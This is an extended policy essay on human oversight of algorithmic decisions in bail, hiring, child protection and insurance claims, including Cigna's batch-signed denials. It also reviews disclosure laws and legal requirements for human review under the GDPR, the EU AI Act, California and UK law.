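The better and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a court could not tell them apart by counting overrides. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to a defendant's mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to unusual cases. After hearing that a released defendant had been involved in a serious violent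 offence, they became more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants.

These estimates rely on extrapolating from released defendants to detained ones, though several ways of doing so gave similar results. They also count new arrests rather than new crimes, and arrests depend partly on whom the police watch.

Greater public scrutiny does not seem to make judges better at using algorithmic advice. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed, and the judges returned to their usual rate soon after the vote.

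Angelova and colleagues (2023) summarise research on other professions, and the results are mixed. Managers who often overrode a hiring algorithm hired worse employees. Many doctors who departed from the guidelines for treating atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, did no better than chance. But doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less than other patients do, perhaps because they know when an exception makes sense.

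### Do overseers correct discriminatory advice?

A reviewer might be worth having even if she makes more mistakes, as long as she stops the machine from discriminating. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes a test of this idea by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to pay back, and the professionals earned more if they chose applicants who had done well.

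Some professionals decided alone. Others got advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" one that used both and strongly favoured men. The experimenters warned those advised by the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed both systems equally often, but not very closely. Even when the AI's recommendation clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that person only about 55 percent of the time. Without AI, they tended to favour women. With the fair AI they no longer did, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women. The fair AI did not reduce discrimination by nationality.

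Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the overseers showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice uncritically. They overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences, and followed the generic AI more often when it matched those preferences. They ignored much of the generic AI's advice, which probably weakened its discrimination somewhat but did not prevent it. In a summary of the experiment, EU Policy Lab (2025) warns that human oversight may even perpetuate discrimination.

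Part of the problem may have been that nobody had told the professionals what to look for. In follow-up interviews, 13 of them asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. They also said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. Most of them would have earned more by following either AI, so the experiment rewarded them for accepting discriminatory advice, as many workplaces do.

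### Child protection workers who improved on the algorithm

Few studies directly compare the fairness of human, machine and combined decisions, as Kaya and Bogers (2026) note about recruiting. The best evidence in favour of human oversight comes from a field experiment in an American child protection agency, reported in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026). Teams of about five social workers had to decide, often within minutes, which reports of suspected abuse or neglect to investigate. For a random selection of families, they could consult an algorithm that scored each child's risk of removal to foster care from 1 to 20, but they were free to ignore the score.

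Among the 4,681 children in the experiment, those whose cases came with a score had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries. Teams with the score got better at finding the children who were in danger, though they did not investigate more families or more children with high scores. Their notes suggest this was because they talked more about custody, siblings and recent changes in the family. The algorithm summarised the family's history, which may have left them more time to discuss its current situation.

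This shows that the algorithm helped the workers. Grimon and Mills also wanted to find out whether the workers improved on the algorithm. Legal constraints prevented them from testing a rule that investigated the 30 percent of children with the highest scores, so they simulated it. Their assumptions favoured the algorithm. For example, they assumed that no child would have been worse off if the rule had cancelled an investigation that workers chose to make. Even so, children did slightly better when workers used the algorithm than under the simulated rule, although the difference could be due to chance.

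The results for fairness were clearer. The simulated rule would have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than workers did without the algorithm, with no sign that the extra investigations would have protected them better. Investigation rates differed less by race, ethnicity, sex and income when workers had the algorithm than under the simulated rule, though some of the estimates are imprecise. The comparison for Black children is especially uncertain because they made up only 4 percent of the sample.

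The agency had deliberately given the workers more information than the algorithm, which used only a family's history. The workers also knew what the caller had just reported. In addition, the algorithm predicted removal to foster care, when the agency needed to know which children an investigation would help. Workers might find it harder to improve on an algorithm with more information and a better target.

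The bail judges also had information that their algorithm lacked, and most of them used it badly. Such information therefore helps only if it is relevant and people know how to use it. Working in teams may also have helped the social workers, but the experiment did not compare teams with individuals.

### Does required oversight protect flawed systems?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that rely on a human to supervise an algorithm. Green argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them, so the policies legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms without fixing them and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm. Suppose a city wants to buy a biased risk tool. Critics might persuade it not to, but a promise that a judge will review every case could reassure the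 public and get the purchase approved. If the judge then fails to correct the bias, the oversight rule has left defendants worse off.

Green would still allow human oversight, but an agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review the plan before the agency could go ahead.

The bail and recruiting studies support Green's doubts about what overseers can do, as does an experiment described in The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*. In that experiment, people did not learn to disregard poor advice, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. But the article also gives examples of successful oversight, such as British child welfare experts correcting an algorithm's errors.

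One reply to Green is that oversight fails when institutions set it up badly. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) takes four requirements for an effective overseer from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over her own conduct (which exhaustion, for instance, can weaken), and the motivation to do the job properly. In workshops, Faas and colleagues gave participants 20 minutes to check how an AI had graded 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every one and found this frustrating and ineffective, which is the fault of the task rather than of human nature.

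A second reply is that a hybrid procedure may decide worse than the machine alone and still be better than the office it replaces, since Vaccaro and colleagues found that people usually decide better with AI than alone. Dropping the oversight requirement could also leave a flawed algorithm in place with nobody to stop it. Green's proposal partly addresses this concern, because an agency would have to justify using the algorithm as well as the human.

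These replies weaken the claim that people cannot oversee algorithms, but not the demand for evidence that they can. Walter (2023) similarly recommends human monitors only where their ability to prevent harm has been proven for the case at hand. That standard makes sense if the monitor's job is to prevent harm, but she may also be there for other reasons.

### What else a human may be there to do

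In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price distinguish nine roles for a human in an automated process. The last column of the table, which is not from their paper, lists evidence that would show whether a particular person fills the role.

| Role | What the human contributes | Evidence that she does it |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Fixes errors and bias, and adapts decisions to unusual cases | Decisions are better with her than without her |
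| Resilience | Takes over or stops the system in an emergency | She has done so, or can do so in a drill |
| Justification | Gives reasons for decisions | She can explain a decision without simply citing the machine |
| Dignity | Treats the person affected as a person | People can reach her and put their case to her |
| Accountability | Answers for what goes wrong | She had the power and knowledge to decide otherwise |
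| Stand-in | Serves as a sign that someone has taken care | People accept decisions more readily when they know about her |
| Friction | Slows the process down | The delay gives someone time to object |
| "Warm body" | Keeps a job in human hands | The job would otherwise disappear |
| Interface | Helps people use the system | Users manage better with her help |

A benefits officer who never corrects the algorithm may still explain its decisions kindly and help people appeal. *Better together*, a legal article unrelated to the child protection experiment, treats accountability and empathy as part of the fairness that human oversight is supposed to provide. On this view, error counts measure only part of what the human is there to do.

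The roles can also conflict. Slowing an ambulance dispatch system to give someone time to object could lead to deaths. A single official who has to correct errors, comfort applicants and keep pace with the system's output may do none of these well. An institution that wants a human "in the loop" therefore has to decide what purpose that person serves before deciding how much time and power to give them.

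### The human who takes the blame

Accountability is the role that can do the most harm to the human who holds it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares some operators to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. These operators instead protect the technology, by taking the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control. The pilots made mistakes, but after years of flying with automation they had little practice in handling such an emergency.

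*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how responsible operators feel when a machine limits their choices. The 274 participants supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, with a few seconds to choose an action in each. An AI left some participants with all six possible actions and others with four, two or one. In the final emergency, the drone crashed whatever they did.

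Participants with one option made better decisions in the first nine emergencies, as one would expect, since the AI always left the correct action available. But they felt less responsible for the crash than the others did, and they did not hold the AI's developer more responsible instead. Participants with two options felt about as responsible as those with six, but their decisions were no more accurate, so limiting choices improved decisions in this experiment only when it left participants no real choice.

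An institution that wanted someone to blame could still name the person who had only one option as the decision-maker. Onlookers might accept this, as they tend to blame the driver of a partly automated car. The participants' feelings suggest that they would find it unfair.

Blame can also shift away from the human. Albright compared judges' bail decisions with and without an algorithm's recommendations. In borderline cases, lenient recommendations made lenient decisions 30 to 40 percent more common. Albright's explanation is that a judge risks less criticism for a mistake if she followed official advice. A judge may find it easier than a junior operator to use the machine as an excuse. If the judge and the machine's makers can blame each other, the defendant may have no one to hold responsible for the decision.

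### How to tell whether an operator serves acceptance alone

An operator's only role is to increase acceptance if decisions are no better with her than without her, she serves no other useful purpose, and people accept decisions more readily because she is there. A low override rate is not enough to show this, even for an insurer's doctor who signs refusals in bulk.

The most direct test is to send a random sample of cases through without human review and compare the results. Where the law or common decency forbids this, an auditor can add cases with known answers to the operator's workload, then estimate h from the cases the machine got wrong and f from those it got right. The auditor must keep these cases from affecting anyone, and the operator must not be able to recognise them.

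We can test whether a human overseer improves decisions only if someone knows the right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that in hiring, an AI's developer and its overseer may disagree about what is fair, so an overseer who departs from the developer's standard might be either making a mistake or correcting one. The article concludes that, for now, only expert testimony can prove that automation bias has affected an overseer.

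Most of the mid-Atlantic bail judges fail the test for correction, since their overrides increased misconduct. They also did little for dignity. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video, lasted less than five minutes, and seldom included a question to the defendant. But they did provide resilience, because when the pandemic stopped the interviews the risk tool depended on, the city suspended the tool and judges could still decide without it.

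So even the judges who made decisions worse were there for more than acceptance. The study also did not measure whether the city's residents would have objected to an algorithm deciding alone. The findings support limiting the weaker judges' overrides while leaving the best 10 percent free to use their judgement. A city would need a reliable way to identify the best judges, and it might struggle to explain why only some judges may overrule the algorithm.

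The child protection workers did much better. They appear to have made investigations fairer than the algorithm alone would have, probably without making them less effective. Reassuring families is very unlikely to have been their main purpose, because many families they decided not to investigate never learned that anyone had reported them.

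## What happens when people learn how much was automated?

Outside experiments, people seldom know how much of a decision a machine produced. Institutions can mislead them in three ways. They can pass a machine off as a human, for example by giving a chatbot a person's name. They can have someone sign decisions without examining them and let people assume the signer reviewed them. Or they can fail to mention what AI contributed to a decision a human did make, as when a radiologist's report leaves out that software first spotted the tumour.

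In *Strange Loops*, Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019) distinguish whether a human is involved in a decision from whether one appears to be, which gives four combinations. They count a human as involved only if she has meaningful discretion over the particular case, so the system's programmers do not count.

| | A human has real influence on the case | No human has real influence on the case |
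|---|---|---|
| **A human appears to be involved** | "Manifest humanity", such as a trial before a judge | "Skeuomorphic humanity", such as a clerk who cannot depart from the rules |
| **No human appears to be involved** | "Faux automation", such as an app that secretly pays people to read users' receipts | "Full automation", such as a lottery |

A skeuomorph is a design feature that survives after losing its function, like the shutter click of a phone camera. Brennan-Marquez and his co-authors apply the idea to people as well as to chatbots. One of their examples is a clerk at a vehicle registration office who rejects a digital insurance card and has no power to make an exception. Pleading with her cannot change the outcome, but a driver may try because she looks like someone who could help. Nominal human sign-off on an automated decision is another example. People cannot contest such decisions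 effectively because they appeal to someone who cannot help them, and the public cannot debate whether to automate a decision if it thinks a human already makes it.

The radiologist's case is harder to classify. She does make the decision, so it counts as manifest humanity, where appearance and reality are supposed to match. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues concede that people may know a human is involved but misjudge her role, and they leave such cases aside to keep the scheme simple. Yet a patient might have asked for a second opinion if they had known how much of the radiologist's opinion came from software.

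The same system can lead people to underestimate automation and to overestimate it. In 2018, Google demonstrated Duplex, an assistant that booked a haircut by telephone with pauses and "mm-hmm"s, without telling the person who answered that it was a machine. After criticism, Google said that Duplex would identify itself. A year later it admitted to the *New York Times* that humans started about 25 percent of Duplex calls and stepped into about 15 percent of the rest, so humans took part in roughly 36 percent of all calls.

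People can also be upset to learn that humans did work they thought was automated. In 2017, users of Expensify, an app for expense reports, were dismayed to learn that workers hired online were reading receipts the users thought a machine was scanning. The users had privacy to worry about, but their reaction suggests that anger at learning how work was done need not come from a dislike of machines.

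### What Cigna's doctors signed

Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had persistent bone pain in 2021, and a blood test showed that he had the vitamin D deficiency his doctor suspected. Cigna, which managed his employer's health insurance, refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not "medically necessary". A doctor who was a medical director at Cigna had signed the denial letter.

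In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum used internal documents and interviews with former employees to describe how Cigna produced such refusals. A system called PXDX, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, compared claims with a list of the tests and treatments Cigna accepted for each illness. It marked mismatches for refusal and sent them to a medical director, who signed the refusals electronically in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said signing fifty took ten seconds.

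According to the documents, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work in total. The doctor who signed van Terheyden's letter refused 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year.

The savings depended on the doctors not reviewing the claims. Former executives said that the usual review by a nurse and then a medical director could cost a few hundred dollars per refusal, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay many small claims. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the list. Its officials expected to refuse over 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal, and a proper review could have cost more than that. The officials acknowledged that the refusals would "create a negative customer experience" but added the test anyway.

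Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to give details. It also said the reviews happen after treatment, so they do not stop anyone from getting care.

Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who developed PXDX, defended it differently. He agreed that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims, but said that the list only picked out claims Cigna had a right to refuse, and that everyone gains when insurers stop paying for unneeded care. If the list was accurate, having doctors read the files would have changed few decisions. Van Terheyden's case suggests it was not always accurate, because an independent doctor later found his test justified and Cigna paid. But a second Cigna doctor had earlier looked at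 his records and upheld the refusal, so reviewing a file did not guarantee a better decision.

One case is also weak evidence of the overall error rate. Appeals could not have revealed it either, since Cigna expected only 5 percent of people to appeal. In a letter to Cigna that ProPublica later reported, Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers argued that if reversal rates for another kind of refusal were any guide, PXDX was making policyholders pay for care their insurance should have covered.

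PXDX was a list of accepted pairings, much simpler than today's AI, and people complained that no doctor had used any judgement. In Pew's 2026 survey, most Americans who were open to AI deciding insurance claims insisted on a final human review. Cigna's signed letters implied that doctors had done such a review, but if the reporting is right, the doctors hardly reviewed the claims.

### Proving that a machine decided

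Policyholders sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Judge Dale Drozd's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), from the US District Court for the Eastern District of California, let some of them continue with claims that Cigna had breached its duties under their insurance plans and broken California's unfair competition law. Drozd dismissed their claims for the unpaid benefits because they had not identified plan terms entitling them to the money, but he allowed them to try again. At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so he has not decided whether they are.

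The plans required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it complied because its doctors used the system. Judge Drozd replied that the plans' wording did not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", as Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports. He added that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request, as the plaintiffs allege, cannot even oversee the algorithm.

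Three of the six plaintiffs could not pursue their complaints about Cigna's PXDX system because they had no evidence that it had processed their claims. A Cigna medical officer stated that everyone refused through PXDX receives a separate letter listing the services, diagnosis codes and coverage policy, and that Cigna had sent none to these three. They believed Cigna often fails to disclose its use of the system, but could not prove it. Other patients face the same difficulty, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat*. Because the insurer has the records, a patient can hardly show that a machine decided her claim unless the insurer tells her.

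Randall Rentsch, another plaintiff, received a letter indicating that PXDX had reviewed his claims, but he says he learned of the practice only from ProPublica's article. Drozd noted the tension between the two statements. Both could be true if the letter named PXDX but did not explain that a doctor would approve its output without reading it. In that case, Rentsch could have learned almost nothing about the automation from the letter that disclosed it.

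The case is still far from a verdict. Cigna (2025) denied that PXDX is an "algorithm". Another plaintiff withdrew in August 2026, leaving two, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Later that month, in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the parties asked the court to give the plaintiffs until 29 October 2026 to argue that they should represent other policyholders. The trial is set for 30 November 2027. A similar case about PXDX is under way in Connecticut.

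### What it costs to admit using AI

Cigna could have said in every letter that a computer had found a mismatch and a doctor had approved the refusal as part of a batch. Experiments suggest why an institution might not want to disclose this.

Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) found that participants rated identical medical advice lower when they thought AI was involved. They were also less willing to follow the advice, even when they were told a physician had worked with the AI. Patients may therefore ignore good advice if their doctor discloses that she used AI.

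Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, report thirteen experiments on people and organisations that disclose using AI, including professors, supervisors, analysts and investment funds. Participants trusted them less than they trusted people and organisations that did not disclose it. Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, and however the experimenters worded it. The loss was smaller, but still present, among participants who liked technology or thought AI was accurate. Schilke and Reimann attribute it to a loss of legitimacy, by which they mean that using AI seems improper for the task. This sense of legitimacy is broader than being entitled to decide, and most of the tasks involved no authority over anyone.

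In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, 2019), almost 700 participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Each participant played with a human or a bot, and the experimenters either told them truthfully which it was or lied. Bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but only when participants thought the bot was human. Participants who knew they were playing a bot did not overcome their bias against bots, even after many rounds with a cooperative partner.

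In this game, concealment benefited the people it deceived because they earned more when they cooperated. A hospital could similarly argue that patients recover better if they do not know which advice came from software. The argument is weakest for decisions like Cigna's. An honest letter would have reduced patients' trust in Cigna, but Cigna had not earned that trust. It depended on the mistaken belief that a doctor had considered their case, which made patients less likely to appeal.

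Admitting how little a human reviewed may also damage legitimacy less than these experiments suggest. When Chen and colleagues told participants that a judge's review was brief, participants still rated the procedure about as fair as a human's own decision. A court that admits to brief reviews might therefore lose little legitimacy, provided that the judge can overrule the algorithm. Patients may react differently to AI in medical advice because they expect personal attention from a doctor, or because they can refuse advice but not a court order. Nobody has tested how patients would react to a doctor who approves fifty refusals in ten seconds.

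### What it costs to be found out

Schilke and Reimann also found that trust fell further when a third party revealed that someone had used AI than when the user admitted it. This suggests that people who expect their AI use to be discovered will lose less trust if they disclose it themselves.

Many institutions will not expect that. Let d be the trust an institution loses by disclosing its use of automation, x the trust it loses if someone else exposes it, and p the chance of exposure. An institution that cares only about trust does better by hiding the automation if:

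p·x < d

If exposure does twice as much damage as disclosure, hiding the automation does less damage on average as long as the chance of exposure is below 50 percent. If exposure does ten times as much, the chance has to be below 10 percent. Cigna had used PXDX for more than a decade before the 2023 report, and journalists needed internal spreadsheets and former employees to describe it. Two former Cigna doctors would not give their names because they feared breaking confidentiality agreements. Such agreements make exposure less likely, while lawsuits and fines make it more damaging. The managers who choose to hide the automation may also have left by the time anyone finds out.

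The experiments leave x uncertain for courts, hospitals and insurers. Learning that a colleague used AI to write a report is much less shocking than learning that a doctor refused your claim without reading it. No experiment seems to have tested what happens when people accept a decision because a human signed it and then learn that she never examined the case. Researchers could test this by giving everyone the same decision and telling some participants at the start that the sign-off was nominal, others afterwards, and the rest never. They should also ask about the institution's other decisions, since people who discover that one was signed without review may stop trusting all its sign-offs, including those of reviewers who do read the files.

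### Do patients want to know?

*Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that 72 percent of US adults think it is extremely or very important that a healthcare provider tells them about using AI in their care, while 7 percent think it is not too important or not important at all. The share who want to be told is 81 percent for diagnoses and the analysis of scans, 64 percent for prescription refills and 56 percent for scheduling an appointment. The published answers do not cover insurance claims.

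People who want to be told about AI do not necessarily oppose it. In the same survey, 66 percent were open to AI analysing scans, usually with a human review, so at least 47 percent must both accept AI in this role and want to know about it. The demand for disclosure is also consistent with the experiments in which disclosure reduced trust, because people have a good reason to ask for information that would change how much they trust someone.

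Most patients do not know how much of their care was automated. Only 16 percent say that a provider has used AI in their care, while 46 percent are not sure. Even among the 16 percent, about a third say they do not understand well how the provider used it. Knowing about AI also does not give patients a choice, and 63 percent of people want a greater say over its use in their care, while 21 percent are comfortable with the say they have.

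The people most likely to want disclosure are not always those most wary of AI. White adults are more likely than Black or Hispanic adults to want to know about AI in diagnoses, scans and lab results, although Black and Hispanic adults have become more pessimistic about its effect on patients' health since 2022. White adults are also the most likely to feel they have little or no say over how AI is used (60 percent, compared with 40 to 43 percent of the other groups).

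### What the law makes institutions disclose

Disclosure laws deal most directly with machines that pass as humans. Since July 2019, California has prohibited companies from using an undisclosed bot to mislead people online about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Utah's law, in force since May 2024 and narrowed in 2025, requires most businesses to identify a chatbot only if a customer clearly asks, but licensed professionals must disclose it unprompted in high-risk conversations. Under Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, providers must design systems that talk to people so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

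Fewer laws require that people be told when AI helped a human make a decision. Since January 2026, Texas has required healthcare providers to tell patients when they use AI in a service or treatment. Article 26 of the EU AI Act goes further by requiring organisations to inform people when a high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them. An amendment has postponed this duty to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring, credit and public benefits. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes pricing health insurance, but apparently not a private insurer's refusal to pay for a blood test.

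None of these laws requires an institution to tell people how long its reviewer spent on their case or how often the reviewer overrules the machine. One California law may encourage nominal sign-off. Since January 2025, it has required clinics to disclose when they use generative AI to write to patients about their health, and to explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message. A patient who receives a message without the notice cannot tell whether the provider read it carefully or approved it quickly along with many others.

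## Where does the law require a human, and what counts as one?

Some laws require a person who can change the answer when software helps make a decision. Telling a patient that software helped to refuse her claim does not give her such a person. Depending on the law, that person makes the decision, supervises the system while it runs, or reviews a case only if someone complains.

### Article 22, step by step

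The best-known of these laws is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data. It remains in force in the EU, according to EdLaw's *Automated individual decision-making*, though Britain has replaced its own version.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), set out three conditions for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply. There must be a decision about a person, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects on her or affect her to a similar degree. The GDPR's own examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without any human intervention. A decision that meets all three conditions is prohibited in principle, even if the person never objects.

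The exceptions are broad. An organisation may automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if she explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards. She can then insist on human intervention, give her own point of view, and contest the decision.

Under the exceptions, a human therefore reviews a decision only after the machine has made it, and only on request. A bank that relied on consent could let software refuse loans and employ a few people to handle complaints. If only 5 percent of refused customers complained, the share Cigna expected to appeal, no human would look at the other 95 percent of refusals.

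Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but the GDPR does not define "solely". The Irish regulator's guide for the public, *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, calls processing automated where it happens "without human intervention". In non-binding joint guidelines in 2018, European regulators rejected a literal reading, which would let an organisation escape Article 22 by having someone click a button. Under the guidelines, a token gesture does not count. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

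Article 22 also gives organisations a reason to exaggerate what their reviewers do. Once a human is meaningfully involved, neither the prohibition nor the right to ask for human intervention applies. If a reviewer only nominally signs off on a refusal, the person refused could lose that right because the organisation claims a human has already considered her case.

### When a score is already a decision

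In *OQ v Land Hessen*, a lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculates scores that predict whether people will repay. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the weight of each factor secret. It added that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

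If SCHUFA's score was not itself a decision, OQ could not get an explanation from either SCHUFA or the lender. SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score but had supposedly decided nothing, and the lender had refused the loan but did not know how the score was calculated. The CJEU saw a gap in legal protection here, and a risk that companies would get around Article 22 by splitting the work between them.

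The EU Court of Justice closed a gap in legal protection by treating the credit score itself as a decision. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse loans to consumers with insufficient scores "in almost all cases". Because the score plays a "determining role" in whether people get credit, calculating it significantly affects them. Nobody disputed that the calculation was automated. SCHUFA's scoring was therefore prohibited unless an exception applied, and the German court seriously doubted that German law provided one.

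A 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog finds it less clear that a score can be a decision, and notes that the ruling relies heavily on the German court's description of what lenders do. In *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, the London barristers' chambers Cloisters welcomes the ruling's focus on effects, because humans seldom question the scores they receive.

The CJEU's ruling makes it harder to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having a person nominally sign off. A bank employee may be the one who refuses the loan, but if she almost always follows a low score, the scoring is still an automated decision. The court did not say how often she must follow the score for the scoring to count as the decision, and a test based only on frequency would also apply to a careful reviewer who seldom finds anything to change.

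The ruling's scope is also uncertain. OQ's problem arose because one company scored her and another refused her. When a single company does both, it has all the information and cannot shift responsibility to another company, so part of the argument for treating the score as a separate decision no longer applies.

### What the EU AI Act asks of an overseer

The EU AI Act classes some systems as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, credit and public benefits. Article 14 requires their developers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively.

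The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, and interpret its output correctly. She must be able to disregard or reverse that output and to stop the system. The developer must also help her stay aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must give the job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

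These duties concern what the overseer is able to do. Article 14 does not generally require her to examine each case or approve each decision before it takes effect. An employer could appoint a well-trained overseer with the power to reverse any rejection, give her thousands of applications a day, and argue that it had complied. A regulator might answer that nobody can oversee a system "effectively" at that speed, but the Act sets no maximum number of cases.

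The Act is stricter about identifying people remotely, for example by matching faces on camera footage. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities.

These oversight duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. Until then, Article 22 is the main general protection, and it covers only decisions without meaningful human involvement.

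### California: who may refuse treatment or dismiss a worker

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, requires a human to make each decision by a health insurer about whether treatment is medically necessary. That person must be a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues involved, and must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Insurers may still use AI, but the software may not itself deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity.

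Cigna's doctors, as ProPublica described them, would fail this test. They were licensed and could have declined to sign, but they did not open patients' files, so they could not have considered anyone's history. But the law has a large gap, because states generally cannot regulate the health plans of employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves.

California's legislature has also approved SB 947, a bill its author calls the No Robo Bosses Act of 2026. It would stop employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. According to *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours*, a human would have to "review and corroborate" the decision if the system was the primary evaluator. Workers would be able to find out that an employer had used AI against them and ask to see the data.

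The bill had gone to Governor Gavin Newsom by 3 September 2026, when CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) said employers "could soon face" it. His approval was far from certain, because he had vetoed an earlier version in October 2025. Bloomberg Law's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025) reports that he said he shared the concerns of the bill's author but found the rules too broad.

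A manager who must corroborate a dismissal has to do more than one who must only approve it, because she presumably needs some support for it besides the system's conclusion. How much more depends on where she looks. Suppose software flags a warehouse worker as slow because his scanner keeps failing. The scanner's log will support the software, since both rely on the same faulty device. She may learn of the fault if she asks the worker.

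### Britain now permits more automation

Until 5 February 2026, British law contained much the same prohibition as Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 then replaced it with new Articles 22A to 22D. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox describes a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards. Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)* counts the Act's data reforms as Britain's most important departure from the GDPR since Brexit.

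A British lender no longer needs one of the three exceptions to let software refuse a loan, but it must tell applicants about such decisions and let them put their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits still apply to decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

Someone who challenges a refusal gets roughly what she would get under the EU's exceptions. The change matters more to people who do not challenge a decision, because more organisations can now decide about them without a human seeing the case.

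The Act improves on Article 22 in one respect, by defining a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. It does not fully define "meaningful", but lets the government specify by regulation what qualifies. A government could use this power to rule out nominal sign-off or to approve cursory reviews. The data protection regulator opened a consultation on draft guidance on 31 March 2026.

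Public bodies have had to work out their own standards in the meantime. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by London's local government innovation office and the law firm Shoosmiths, advises that review must be timely, meaningful and competent, and "more than a token gesture". It also points out that human review has two functions in British law. It helps determine whether a decision is solely automated, and it is one of the safeguards for decisions that are.

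### Utah removes the doctor in stages

Utah lets selected companies test AI services without enforcing some state laws against them. In January 2026 it announced a trial in which an AI system made by Doctronic renews prescriptions for about 190 drugs. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes the original plan, under which physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each drug class and the AI would then handle that class on its own. The AI may not start new treatments or prescribe controlled substances.

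The state cannot waive federal law, which technically does not allow AI to handle prescriptions either. But the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported in October that a physician still had to approve every prescription renewal the AI system recommended. The agreement covers only twelve months from signing, which Open Minds dates to October 2025, so the trial would need an extension to reach its later stages.

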